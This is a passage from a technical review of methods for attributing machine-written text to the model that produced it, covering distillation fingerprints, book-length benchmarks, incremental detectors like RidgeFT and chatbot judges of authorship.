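| Qwen3 8B | Gemini | 63.3% | 1.5% |

The attribution shares include the rejected texts. The teacher ranked first in all six cases, including those of two students that shared a teacher but had different base models. The method rejected 68% and 75% of texts from two comparison models with no reported distillation from these families.

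Identifying a student's teacher from 2,000 texts is much easier than attributing a single text. More than a third of the last student's texts were attributed to the wrong family, but Gemini still had the largest share, so the errors didn't change the result. ATLAS had also trained on the exact versions of most of the teachers, so this is weak evidence about teachers newer than the detector.

Modarres and colleagues could still tell student models from their teachers 75% of the time for a Llama pair, 78% for a Gemma pair and 99.6% for a Mistral pair.

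Ko and colleagues then tested models whose teachers, if they had any, are unknown. 85% of Kimi K2.6's texts most resembled Claude's, and 92% of Grok 4.7's most resembled GPT's. This resemblance doesn't prove distillation, because a model could also pick up a rival's style from chatbot text on the web.

The same results show how quickly a family's style can change. ATLAS attributed 94% of the texts by MiniMax's M2.7 to Claude, but 56% of those by the company's M3 to GPT. It split the texts by DeepSeek's V3.2 among all three families, with 42% attributed to GPT, but attributed 91% of those by V4 Pro to GPT. A detector that had learned DeepSeek's style from V3.2 would have relied on the wrong features to identify V4 Pro.

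## What happens with a model the detector never saw?

A detector trained on GPT, Claude and Gemini has no correct label for a text by DeepSeek, so the best it can do is abstain. Researchers measure how often detectors do this with a leave-one-out test, in which they exclude each generator from training in turn and count an abstention on its texts as correct.

The result depends heavily on which unseen model wrote the text. The three Copyleaks classifiers disagreed on every text by Grok-1, and so abstained, but they unanimously attributed three-quarters of the texts by DeepSeek-R1 to OpenAI.

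A detector that abstained on every text would get a perfect score on unseen models, so researchers also report each detector's score on known models at the same threshold.

### Ten models and 325 books

Shetty and colleagues ran the test on GhostWriteBench, their collection of 325 machine-written books that average 49,000 words. The ten generators are GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, two Qwen3 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2. Each model planned its book, then wrote it in segments, guided by the outline, a running summary and the previous segment.

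Shetty and colleagues randomly divided the models into five with many training books (10 to 35 each) and five with only 3 to 5, and did this three times. For each division, they used two further books from each model to tune one confidence threshold per method, which they kept for every test. The table gives macro-F1 for the models with many books, with standard deviations over the three divisions after the ±. DeTeCtive is a contrastive network, and TopFormer is a version of RoBERTa with an extra layer that describes the shape of its internal representation. The last column is the AUROC for separating books by known models from books by held-out ones, which needs no threshold.

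| Method | Known models, familiar genres | Known models, new genres | Held-out model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *N*-grams | **0.96** | **0.92** | 0.28 ± 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | **0.96** | 0.90 | 0.29 ± 0.05 | 0.83 |
| TopFormer | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.46 ± 0.27 | 0.80 |
| DeTeCtive | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.49 ± 0.22 | 0.81 |
| TRACE, ranks | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.20 ± 0.08 | 0.72 |
| TRACE, entropy, compared by overlap | 0.91 | 0.82 | **0.58** ± 0.20 | **0.92** |
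| TRACE, entropy, compared by slope | **0.96** | 0.82 | 0.37 ± 0.03 | **0.92** |

New genres lower these methods' scores by 4 to 14 points, while a new model lowers most of them by about half or more. The held-out scores also overstate how often the detectors were right. The correct answer for every book in that test is "none of these", so precision is always 1 and F1 is presumably 2*R*/(1 + *R*), where *R* is the share of books the detector rejected. A detector that rejects 40% of the books scores 0.57. On this reading, even the best version of TRACE named the wrong author for at least four books in ten.

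### Much of the damage comes from the threshold

The *n*-gram detector's three scores averaged 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.35, so two must have been close to zero and the third about 0.7 or 0.8. The tuning had picked a threshold of 0.40 in two of the divisions and 0.75 in the third, which probably explains the difference.

The AUROC column supports this. At 0.90, the *n*-gram detector was almost as good as TRACE at giving unfamiliar books a lower confidence than familiar ones, but in two of the three divisions the threshold was too low to separate the two. Shetty and colleagues had only about 20 books for choosing the threshold, two from each of ten models.

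A builder can prepare a detector for unseen models by treating some known models as unknown during tuning. *DistDNA* (2026) does this for a related task, identifying a model from its answers to a set of prompts, which give much more evidence than one found text. The method removes one, two or four known models from its list at a time. A small classifier then learns to tell a match with the true model from a match with the most similar model left after the true one is removed. In tests with 24 known models and 6 unseen ones, a strict setting still accepted 18% of the unknown cases and rejected 15.5% of the known ones. Better tuning evidently helps, but there is still a trade-off between the two kinds of error.

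A detector that recognises hardly any known sources can still look good on held-out models, so a rejection score means little without the score on known sources. Among the models with few training books, a detector based on average token rank scored 0.40 on held-out models and 0.00 on known ones.

### How TRACE works

The TRACE fingerprint uses the token statistics described earlier, rank and entropy, but it keeps their order instead of averaging them. The entropy version has five steps:

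1. Run the book through GPT-2 and record the entropy at each token.
2. Pair each value with the one before it. Entropies of 1.4, 0.2, 3.1 and 0.9 give the pairs (1.4, 0.2), (0.2, 3.1) and (3.1, 0.9).
3. Plot all the pairs as points on a square and smooth them into a map of 50 × 50 cells, which shows how often each kind of step occurs.
4. Make one such map for every training book.
5. Make a map for the new book, find the most similar training map and name the model that wrote that training book. If even the best match is too poor, abstain.

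Suppose the entropies in one book alternate between 1 and 3, while another book has a long run of 1s followed by an equally long run of 3s. Both average 2, so a detector based on averages can't tell them apart. On the map, the first book's points lie at (1, 3) and (3, 1), and nearly all of the second book's lie at (1, 1) and (3, 3).

One way to compare two maps *f* and *g* is the Jensen–Shannon distance,

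√(½ *D*(*f* ‖ *m*) + ½ *D*(*g* ‖ *m*)),

where *m* is the average of the two maps and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 for identical maps and 1 for maps with no overlap, so the two books in the example are almost as far apart as possible. The other way is to treat each map as a landscape and compare the slopes at each point.

The rank version of TRACE first sorts the ranks into 50 groups that should each occur about equally often. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a map with a row and a column for every rank would have 2.5 billion cells, nearly all empty. Grouping loses detail, and the rank version did worse than the entropy versions throughout.

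TRACE doesn't learn boundaries between models, and Shetty and colleagues think this is why it works better on new models. The argument for ATLAS is similar. TRACE also works best when there is little training data. For models with 3 to 5 training books, its slope version scored 0.67 on familiar genres and 0.49 on new ones, while the best other methods scored 0.53 and 0.27.

Shetty and colleagues trained the detectors only on machine-written books, then tested them on books by ten human authors from Project Gutenberg, an online library of free books. Both entropy versions of TRACE rejected every human book, for a score of 1.00. The *n*-gram detector scored 0.48 and DeTeCtive 0.16, so DeTeCtive attributed most of the human books to a language model. Average predictability cannot explain TRACE's result, because human books were not consistently more or less predictable than machine-written ones.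 Under a larger GPT-2 model, a sample of 100 human books had about the same perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) as GPT-5.1's books, at 31.4 and 31.7, and a lower perplexity than GPT-4.1's, at 40.6.

But most Project Gutenberg books are old enough to be out of copyright, so TRACE may have been partly detecting their age. The result doesn't show that it would reject a novel written last year.

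TRACE also needs a lot of text. The entropy version reached its full accuracy at about 10,000 tokens and the rank version at about 50,000. Shetty and colleagues describe shorter texts as an open problem, so TRACE can't yet be used on student essays or news articles.

The TRACE paper calls the method robust to the choice of the model that measures entropy, and this mostly held on known sources when there were enough training books. On held-out models, however, the slope version scored 0.37 with GPT-2, 0.54 with OLMo and 0.69 with Gemma. Differences that large suggest that another set of books could easily change the ranking of methods in the table.

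### Mistaking a new model for its sibling

Six of the ten models in GhostWriteBench share a family with another model in the benchmark: the two GPT models, the two Geminis and the two Qwens. If a detector that never saw GPT-4.1 attributes a GPT-4.1 book to GPT-5.1, the answer is wrong but still useful. Shetty and colleagues therefore rescored the held-out tests, counting an answer as correct if it named a model from the right family.

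| Method | Abstained, few-book group | Right family, few-book group | Abstained, many-book group | Right family, many-book group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *N*-grams | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| TopFormer | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| DeTeCtive | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| TRACE, entropy, overlap | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.19 |

The three neural networks often named the sibling when the held-out model came from the group with few training books, and seldom did so otherwise. This is probably because of how the models were randomly divided. In two of the three divisions, every pair of siblings was split between the groups, so a held-out model from the group with few books had a sibling with many, which the detector had learned well, while a held-out model from the other group had a sibling with only 3 to 5 books, which the detector could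 barely recognise. If this is right, a detector is most likely to confuse a new model with a relative when it has learned the relative thoroughly, as a commercial detector would have.

The scores for individual models, averaged over seven methods, also fit this pattern. The easiest held-out models to reject were DeepSeek (0.53), Claude (0.51) and Kimi (0.47), none of which has a sibling in the collection. The hardest were Gemini Pro (0.17) and the two Qwens (0.20 and 0.24).

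This is a strong reason to label texts by model family. Many of these confident errors would then be correct answers, and the detector would abstain only on models with no known relatives, which seem to be easier to reject.

### The same test in six languages

Six months later, Greco and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, published MultiGhostBench, which extends the test to English, German, Italian, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Its 928 books average 59,000 words and come from five models: Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 235B and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The table gives the scores on held-out models when each known model had 10 to 30 training books in the same language. XLM-RoBERTa is a multilingual encoder, and the TRACE column gives scores for the entropy version that compares maps by overlap.

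| Language | *N*-grams | XLM-RoBERTa | DeTeCtive | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | **0.98** | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| German | **1.00** | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Italian | **1.00** | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Spanish | **0.99** | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Russian | 0.73 | 0.47 | **0.76** | 0.32 |
| Chinese | **0.95** | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

The *n*-gram detector was one of the worst at rejecting held-out models on GhostWriteBench, but it is the best here in five of the six languages. With only 1 to 5 training books per model, however, the slope version of TRACE did best on held-out models in English, Italian and Russian, XLM-RoBERTa did best in German, and the *n*-gram detector did best only in Spanish and Chinese.

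The threshold again explains much of the reversal. On MultiGhostBench, tuning set the *n*-gram detector's threshold between 0.66 and 0.96, much higher than the 0.40 it had set in two of GhostWriteBench's divisions. (Confidences also tend to be higher with five candidates than with ten, so the thresholds aren't strictly comparable.) A high threshold can make the detector worse on known models. Without a threshold, it named the right model for every German test book by a known model. With a threshold of 0.94, its F1 fell to 0.80 on familiar genres and 0.66 on new ones. In English there was no such drop, and the detector scored 1.00 on known models in both cases and 0.98 on held-out ones.

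More training data usually helps, but it can also lower a network's score on held-out models. When XLM-RoBERTa was trained on more books, that score fell from 0.49 to 0.33 in English, from 0.32 to 0.20 in Italian and from 0.70 to 0.65 in Chinese. It rose in the other three languages. Greco and colleagues suggest that the network became overconfident and attributed books to known models when it should have rejected them. That is plausible, but each language had only 52 to 61 test books in all, so a few books could account for the smaller changes. DeTeCtive, also a neural network, improved in all six languages.

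A detector may also reject a text by a model it was trained on. Greco and colleagues trained detectors in one language and tested them on the same five models in another. With its threshold, the *n*-gram detector trained on Italian scored zero in every other language. Without the threshold, it scored 0.96 on Spanish, 0.96 on English and 0.90 on Russian. It usually picked the right model, but the threshold rejected the text because the detector's confidence was low. Greco and colleagues nevertheless take such results as a sign that its features are tied to the language. XLM-RoBERTa trained on Italian scored 0.98 on Spanish and 0.81 on Chinese with its threshold in place.

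When a detector abstains, the user can therefore conclude only that the text is unlike the training data. The cause could be a new model, a new language or a new genre.

### Adding the new model afterwards

Once a developer knows that a new model exists, they can collect some of its texts and add it as a source. Retraining the detector on all the texts, old and new, works but takes time, and the developer may no longer have the old texts or the right to use them. Training the existing network further on only the new texts leads to catastrophic forgetting, in which the network gets worse at recognizing the earlier sources.

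Suppose a softmax network has been trained to distinguish human, GPT, Claude and Gemini texts, and a developer trains it further on 1,000 texts by Llama. Because every new example has the label "Llama", the network can reduce its loss by raising the Llama score for all texts, and the new data contains no GPT texts that would increase the loss when mislabelled. The training also changes the encoder, which produces the features that all the old outputs depend on. After a few passes, the network labels many GPT texts "Llama" and confuses GPT with Claude more often than before.

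Liu and colleagues' detector dropped to an F1 of 0.60 in this way, and they tried several standard remedies. One keeps a few old texts and mixes them in. Another penalises changes to the network's earlier outputs. A third, called BiC, corrects the final layer's bias towards the new source. They also tried methods that leave the network unchanged and learn the new source from 1, 5 or 20 examples. The most stable of these assigned each text to the source with the nearest average embedding, but extra examples helped only a little.

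*When New Generators Arrive* (Sun, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RidgeFT, which fine-tunes a RoBERTa or DeBERTa encoder on the initial sources, then freezes it to avoid forgetting. RidgeFT applies two fixed transformations to the encoder's output. The first shrinks the directions in which texts by the same source differ most, because those differences probably come from subject or length. The second computes 4,096 random combinations of the result and sets negative values to zero, giving a list *z* of 4,096 numbers for each text. This step lets a linear classifier draw more complicated boundaries.

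The final layer uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. For each source *c*, it looks for weights *w_c* that give a score near 1 to the texts of that source and near 0 to all others. It minimises

Σᵢ *ωᵢ* (*w_c* · *zᵢ* − *yᵢ*)² + *λ*‖*w_c*‖²,

where *yᵢ* is 1 if text *i* came from source *c* and 0 if it didn't. The factor *ωᵢ* makes every source count equally, however many texts it has, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. No gradual training is necessary, because the best weights have a formula:

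*w_c* = (Σₛ *ωₛAₛ* + *λI*)⁻¹ *ω_c q_c*.

Here *Aₛ* is the sum of *zz*ᵀ over the texts of source *s*, *q_c* is the sum of *z* over the texts of source *c*, and *I* is the identity matrix. The formula needs only these sums from the old texts, so the developer can delete the texts. To add Llama, the developer computes its two sums and solves the formula again for every source.

Suppose a detector with one feature and no penalty is trained on one GPT text with the value 2 and one Claude text with the value 1. The GPT weight is 2/(2² + 1²), or 0.4, so the GPT text scores 0.8 for GPT. Now add a Llama text that also has the value 2. The GPT weight becomes 2/(2² + 1² + 2²), or about 0.22, which can be calculated from the old sums and the new text's value. A text with the value 2 now scores 0.44 for both GPT and Llama, which is correct because this feature can't separate the two.

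### How well the additions work

Sun and colleagues tested RidgeFT on academic writing and social media posts, using texts from humans and five models for each. They began with three, four or five of the six sources and added the rest one at a time. Most rival methods could keep 100 old texts per source, while RidgeFT kept none. The first two rows of the table are averages over both kinds of text and both encoders.

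| Test | Measured on | Best rival | RidgeFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source added to five | All six sources | 0.849 | **0.886** |
| One source added to five | The new source | 0.697 | **0.804** |
| First source added to four, academic texts | All five sources | 0.797 | **0.862** |
| Second source added, academic texts | All six sources | 0.730 | **0.838** |

The update took a few seconds on one graphics processor, while retraining on all 94,000 texts took about 50 minutes. The update also needed few examples. With GPT-4o mini as the new source, F1 stayed between 0.908 and 0.919 when Sun and colleagues cut the new model's texts to as little as 5% of the full set.

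RidgeFT accounts for only a small part of the large gain over Liu and colleagues' 0.66. BiC with a RoBERTa encoder averaged 0.66 on academic texts in their study and 0.85 in the RidgeFT study, where RidgeFT with the same encoder averaged 0.88. Most of the gain probably comes from how the two teams trained their networks.

Accuracy still falls as the number of sources grows. In one test, Sun and colleagues trained the encoder on text from humans and three models from 2023, then added four models in order of release. F1 over all sources fell from 0.956 to 0.795. It was 0.888 for the original four sources and 0.702 for the newest model. In another test, the number of sources grew from 6 to 18 and F1 fell from 0.965 to 0.779. F1 fell to 0.290 for a simpler method that uses the same frozen encoder and compares each text with the average of each source.

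The decline occurs because a frozen encoder can only reuse features it learned for the first few sources. If a later model's text differs from GPT's in a way that never helped to separate the original sources, the encoder may have discarded that information, and no final layer can recover it. Sun and colleagues suggest retraining the encoder occasionally and using the low-compute updates in between.

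RidgeFT also cannot abstain. It names the source with the highest score, so it will mislabel every text by a new model until someone notices that model and collects examples.

### Compared with adding one yes-or-no detector

RidgeFT's final layer is a one-vs-rest scheme. Each set of weights is fitted separately to distinguish one source from all the others, using the regularised least squares that Rifkin and Klautau tested in 2004. This layer seems to account for most of RidgeFT's performance. In a test on science texts with GPT-4o mini as the new source, ridge regression applied directly to the encoder's output scored 0.887 over all sources, and adding the two transformations raised the score to 0.919.

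In the usual one-vs-rest system, training a separate network for Llama can't cause forgetting, but the old detectors don't learn to reject Llama's texts. RidgeFT corrects all the old detectors at once, as the one-feature example shows.

| | One new separate detector | RidgeFT |
|---|---|---|
| Old texts needed | Yes, as negative examples | No, only stored sums |
| Old detectors learn about the new source | No | Yes |
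| New source can have features of its own | Yes | No, the encoder is frozen |
| Old thresholds remain valid | Yes, for the old sources | No, all scores change |

For a developer who adds a source every month, RidgeFT's approach looks better, mainly because of the second row. A separate detector makes more sense when the new model is very unlike the old ones, or when the developer can't easily revalidate the old detectors. A developer could also combine the two by using a shared frozen encoder for routine additions and training a full new network for any source the shared encoder handles badly.

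None of these studies tests a standard one-vs-rest system on text by an unseen generator. The two book benchmarks compare multi-class classifiers with fingerprints, and RidgeFT's one-vs-rest layer always assigns the text to a source. Dhanani and Rafi's one-vs-rest system could output "none", but it did little better than guessing on single replies. Thorat and Yang trained classifiers to distinguish human from machine text, and those for OpenAI models had an average AUROC of 0.976 on opinion posts by OpenAI's models. A GPT detector would therefore probably label text by an unseen GPT model as GPT text, which is correct if the label only identifies the model family. However, Thorat and Yang's classifiers were not trained to tell one model from another.

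The claim that one-vs-rest handles classes it wasn't trained on better than softmax therefore still rests on image experiments, where its advantage was clear with ten classes but nearly disappeared with a hundred. Anyone could run the missing comparison on GhostWriteBench, whose books are public. It would require one yes-or-no detector for each of nine models, a softmax classifier with the same encoder, and thresholds tuned on models that both systems treat as unknown.

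## Can a general-purpose chatbot name the source?

Nearly all the detectors described so far learned from labelled texts and could name only the sources in their training data. A user can also paste an essay into a chatbot and ask which model wrote it. The chatbot has no fixed list of sources, and it has trained on huge amounts of text, some of it written by other chatbots.

Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 developers each write 25 stories, 25 news articles and 25 op-eds, which came to 2,542 texts after a few refusals. The models date from September 2024 to October 2026, and all received the same prompts. Five chatbots then judged the texts one at a time, with no web access, no examples and no list of candidates. Each had to name the developer, family and version, state how confident it was and quote its evidence.

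The prompt asked which AI model wrote the text, so there was no human class. Anyone using this method would first have to establish that a machine wrote the text. The best chatbots rarely mislabel human text as machine-written when given that task.

| Judge | Right developer: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google texts | Right developer: other eight | Right developer: all texts | Right product line | Right exact model |
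|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | **99.8%** | **35.1%** | **59.9%** | **41.0%** | **10.7%** |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 49.7% | 31.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 44.8% | 27.9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 22.6% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

A product line here means something like Claude Opus, which is narrower than the Claude family. Fable 5.2 named the wrong developer for only two of the 973 texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its overall accuracy is much lower because 21 of the 34 models came from the other eight developers.

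### New versions and other languages

The judges seldom named the exact model and usually gave an older one from the same developer. A chatbot is unlikely to name a version that didn't exist when its training data was collected. Fable 5.2 named the right version for 64% of texts by the three models released before mid-2025, about a quarter of texts by models released in the second half of 2025 (a figure implied by the totals), and only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

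Opus 5.5 still named the right developer for 94.7% of texts by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 98.7% of texts by Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although both models were released after it. ATLAS, the method of Ko and colleagues, reached only 84.3% on new versions, but its texts were much shorter. The typical text here had about 1,000 words or more. Only 29 of the 973 texts from the three big developers were under 500 words, so the results are weak evidence about short passages. Argon was right for 94.7% of texts between 500 and 999 words and for about 99% of longer ones.

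Opus 5.5 also judged 1,188 op-eds in Bulgarian, French, Hindi, Japanese, Polish, Russian and Spanish. It named the right developer for 98.2% of those from the big three, compared with 99.1% in English. Trained detectors usually need training text in each language to do this well.

### Scores that come from a default answer

GPT-6.1 Sol named OpenAI as the source of 83% of the texts by OpenAI's models, but also of about 70% of all other texts. A judge that always answered "OpenAI" would be right for every OpenAI text, 31% of texts from the big three and 12% of all texts.

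DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did slightly worse than that. It named OpenAI or Anthropic 99% of the time, and never named Google or correctly identified one of its own texts. It named OpenAI for 31% of OpenAI's texts and about 60% of the others, so an "OpenAI" answer made OpenAI less likely to be the source. Sol, by contrast, had some ability to recognise Claude, naming Anthropic for 68% of Claude's texts and about 16% of the rest.

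The better judges also overused the big names, as the precision of their answers shows.

| Judge | "Anthropic" was right | "OpenAI" was right | Any of the other eight was right | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 51% | 39% | 79% | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42% | 33% | 76% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36% | 34% | 58% | 0.30 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37% | 14% | 21% | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17% | 6% | 14% | 0.04 |

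Fable 5.2 correctly attributed every OpenAI text, but more than half of the texts it attributed to OpenAI had a different source. Almost all of these came from the other eight developers, whose texts it attributed to OpenAI about 30% of the time.

Precision would be higher where those developers' texts are less common than in this test. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each produced 30% of the texts and the other eight developers together produced 10%. If Fable 5.2 made errors at the same rates, its "OpenAI" verdicts would be right about 91% of the time. An investigator who expects a lot of text from Chinese open-weight models should trust an "OpenAI" verdict much less.

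### Why Kimi K3 passes for Claude

Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. They attributed most texts by several other new models to GPT. Fable 5.2's results on successive releases suggest that something changed in 2026. The percentages below are the shares of texts for which Fable 5.2 named the right developer.

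| Developer | Earlier releases | Newest releases | Usual answer for the newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 93%, K2.6 77% | Kimi K3 0% | Claude |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 80%, Qwen3.6 89% | Qwen3.8 27B 1%, Qwen3.8 Max 0% | GPT |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.7 26%, GLM-5.1 11% | GLM-5.3 0% | Claude |
| MiniMax | M2.5 7% | M3 0%, M3.1 Flash 0% | GPT |
| xAI | – | Grok 4.7 5% | GPT |

One explanation is that Kimi K3 picked up Claude's style through distillation. The other is that the judges name a familiar model when they don't recognise a text. Most of the newest releases in the table came out after June 2026, when Fable 5.2's training data ends, so the timing fits the second explanation too.

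Judges do sometimes fall back on Claude as a default answer. Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed 88% and 93% of the texts by the older Kimi K2 to Claude, but their explanations cited few of the traits they associate with Claude. They cited far more of these traits for K3's texts. All three judges noted the same dry wit in K3's texts that they found in Claude's, and Argon also noted spaced dashes and asides in parentheses.

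A judge's explanations can't settle the question, since a judge that has decided on Claude may simply look for Claude's habits. Desai and colleagues therefore compared the models' styles without using a chatbot. They measured how often each model used the 150 most common words, along with 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting. They converted each rate to a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for all texts. The distance between models *a* and *b*, known as Burrows' Delta, is

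Δ(*a*, *b*) = (1/*m*) Σ_f |*z*_af − *z*_bf|,

where *f* runs over the *m* features. Suppose the average rate of "the" is 60 per thousand words, with a standard deviation of 10. A model that uses it 70 times has a *z*-score of 1 and one that uses it 55 times has −0.5, so this word contributes 1.5 to the sum.

Two random halves of the same model's texts are about 0.2 apart in style. The newest Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax releases, except Qwen3.8 27B, were only 0.21 to 0.24 from the nearest model by a big developer, while these companies' earlier releases were at least 0.27 away. Across all models outside the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, the judges tended to attribute more of a model's texts to Claude the closer its style was to Claude's relative to GPT's (a rank correlation of 0.85), which wouldn't happen if they were guessing blindly.

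Recent models might also resemble each other because many now write densely, packing more information into fewer words. Desai and colleagues used six measures of density to remove this effect and recalculated the distances. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were still closest to a Claude model, and the newest Qwen and MiniMax models were still closest to a GPT model. The shifts towards GPT were as large as before, but those towards Claude typically fell to 60% of their original size. Kimi K3's fell to 48%, so density may account for about half of its move towards Claude.

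The resemblance is therefore real, but stylometry can't show how it arose. There is other evidence of distillation for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. A US government advisory states that Moonshot trained K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter, reported that Moonshot ran a campaign to extract Claude's outputs from May to July 2026, and K3 came out in July. Anthropic also reported a 17-day campaign by Zhipu in June and July, shortly before GLM-5.3 came out.

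Alibaba's models fit this pattern less well. Anthropic reported that Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.7, yet Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 89% of Qwen3.6 27B's texts to Alibaba. Perhaps Alibaba used Claude mainly to teach skills such as coding, which may not make a model's prose resemble Claude's, or used it mainly for other models in the series.

Attribution also depends on which answers are available. ATLAS could choose only among GPT, Claude and Gemini, and it attributed most of Kimi K2.6's texts to Claude, but Fable 5.2 usually named Moonshot, Kimi's developer.

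### How the judges describe each style

Together, the judges' explanations describe each developer's style. To compile this description, Desai and colleagues split the explanations into separate observations, and Opus 5.5 grouped those that described the same trait. It then labelled each observation without seeing which judge had made it or which developer it pointed to. The table combines the main traits that the better judges cited.

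| | Stories | News | Op-eds | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Aphorisms, clipped dialogue, one-line paragraphs | Hedged claims, gaps in the evidence pointed out | Aphorisms, balanced contrasts | Curly quotation marks, no comma before the last "and" in a list |
| Claude | Recurring motifs, quiet endings, clauses joined by repeated "and" | Reactions from several sides, polished quotations | Accurate real-world detail, fair treatment of opponents | Spaced dashes |
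| Gemini | Stacked adjectives, clusters of sensory detail | Invented sources and quotations, stock names | Intensifiers, clichés | Curly and straight quotation marks mixed |

The judges' descriptions agree well, but that doesn't prove that the traits led to their answers. Testing this would require removing a trait from the texts and seeing whether the judges' accuracy fell, as Sun and colleagues did with trained classifiers. Punctuation is the most doubtful evidence. In one correct verdict on a story by Gemini 3 Flash, Fable 5.2 relied partly on mixed apostrophes and trailing spaces, which it called much more specific to Gemini than the writing style, but a word processor could easily remove both.

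Sol's and DeepSeek's descriptions were much poorer. Both models attributed to GPT traits that they found more often in other developers' texts than in GPT's.

### Recognising one's own text

Earlier studies often tested whether a model could recognise its own writing. Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *I know myself better, but not really greatly*, gave six models a mixture of human and machine-written texts and asked them which were which. Five of the six did best on their own texts, but with F1 scores of only 0.59 to 0.71.

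Their explanations were often wrong too. GPT-4o correctly identified 78 of 100 human texts, but human annotators rejected its reasoning for 37 of those 78. Allowing the answer "undecided" helped, and raised GPT-4o's F1 on a sample of its own and human texts from 0.73 to 0.80. (The annotators, who knew where each text came from, decided which texts should count as undecided.)

In the 2026 results, chatbots no longer do better on their own text. Opus 5.5 named Anthropic for 83.8% of its own texts, its lowest score for any of the 13 models from the big three. Argon named Google for 86.7% of its own texts and for all texts by the older Gemma 3. A likely reason is that a chatbot learns to recognise models from the text in circulation when it is trained, which includes plenty by its predecessors but almost none of its own.

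Chatbots have become much better at telling human prose from machine prose. Desai and colleagues gave 72 models the same prompt and documents and asked whether a human or a machine wrote the prose. Accuracy was 55% for GPT-4o (2024), 75% for GPT-5.2 (2025) and 94% for Fable 5.2. Better prompting seems to matter less. Sol's accuracy on prose was 88.3% with a bare question and 89.8% with a detailed prompt that asked for evidence.

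Desai and colleagues suggest that exposure explains part of the change, because newer models train on a web with far more machine-written text. Exposure would also explain why the judges are best at identifying text from the three most widely used developers' models, though distillation could produce the same gap.

The improvement doesn't extend to computer code. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) asked current commercial models whether they had written a given solution to a programming exercise. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on its own solutions and on others' solutions, was between 49% and 58%, where guessing gets 50%. When the models had to pick their own solution from a pair, their success rate correlated strongly (0.93) with how often their own solution was the longer one.

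Barkhordar and Thapa then stripped comments, type hints and local variable names from the code. Ten of the twelve results they retested were at chance, and the other two reflected a remaining difference in length. A trained classifier could still separate most pairs of models, so the code contained evidence of its source that the chatbots didn't use.

### Compared with trained detectors

No trained attribution detector has been tested on these 2,542 texts, so there is no direct comparison of accuracy. GPT, Claude and Gemini may be fairly easy to tell apart here, because each of their models was closest to another model from the same developer when measured by Burrows' Delta, for all three kinds of writing. That test averages many texts per model, which is much easier than identifying the source of a single text, but the result suggests that a trained classifier would do well too.

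The price comparison comes from the simpler task of telling human from machine text. At standard prices, Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, Fable 5.2 cost $195, and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 cost $376. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram, and the company supplied credits for the research, though the result is unfavorable to its product. For attribution, Desai and colleagues estimate a total cost of about $1,000, which is roughly seven cents per verdict, or somewhat more because the estimate leaves out some runs. They give no comparable figure for a trained attribution network, which costs money to train but can then run on the user's own computer.

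A chatbot also gives reasons that a reader can check against the text, while a neural classifier usually gives only scores. When two judges decided whether a human or a machine wrote the same prose and explained why, they largely cited the same evidence, with an overlap (F1) of 0.74 to 0.81. They agreed less about which evidence was decisive (0.63 to 0.68). These scores measure only whether the explanations match, so two judges could agree on a bad reason.

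The stated confidences are hard to use as they stand. On texts from the big three, Fable 5.2 almost always named the right developer but never gave a confidence of 0.75 or more. Argon gave at least 0.75 for 99% of these texts. The prompt asked for confidence in the whole answer, including the version, and by that standard Argon was far too confident, since it named the exact model for at most about 19% of these texts.

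Argon's confidence is more useful for ranking its answers. It named the right developer for 89.5% of texts when its confidence was between 0.75 and 0.85, and for 99% when it was 0.90 or more. A user could calibrate these confidence scores on texts of known origin, as with any other detector. But Desai and colleagues break down accuracy by confidence only for texts from the big three. They don't report whether the judges were less confident when they attributed Kimi K3's texts to Claude, so it's unclear whether a confidence threshold would filter out those errors.

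## How much weight can a single verdict bear?

An accuracy figure averages over thousands of test texts, but a teacher or an editor usually has a verdict on a single text and needs to know how likely it is to be right. That probability depends partly on how common the named source is among the texts the detector checks.

### When the named source is rare

Suppose Claude wrote 20 of 1,000 texts, and a detector correctly flags 98% of Claude's texts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On average, it flags 19.6 texts correctly and 9.8 wrongly. One flag in three is therefore wrong, even though the detector classifies about 99% of all the texts correctly. If it wrongly flagged only 0.01% of the rest, about one flag in 200 would be wrong.

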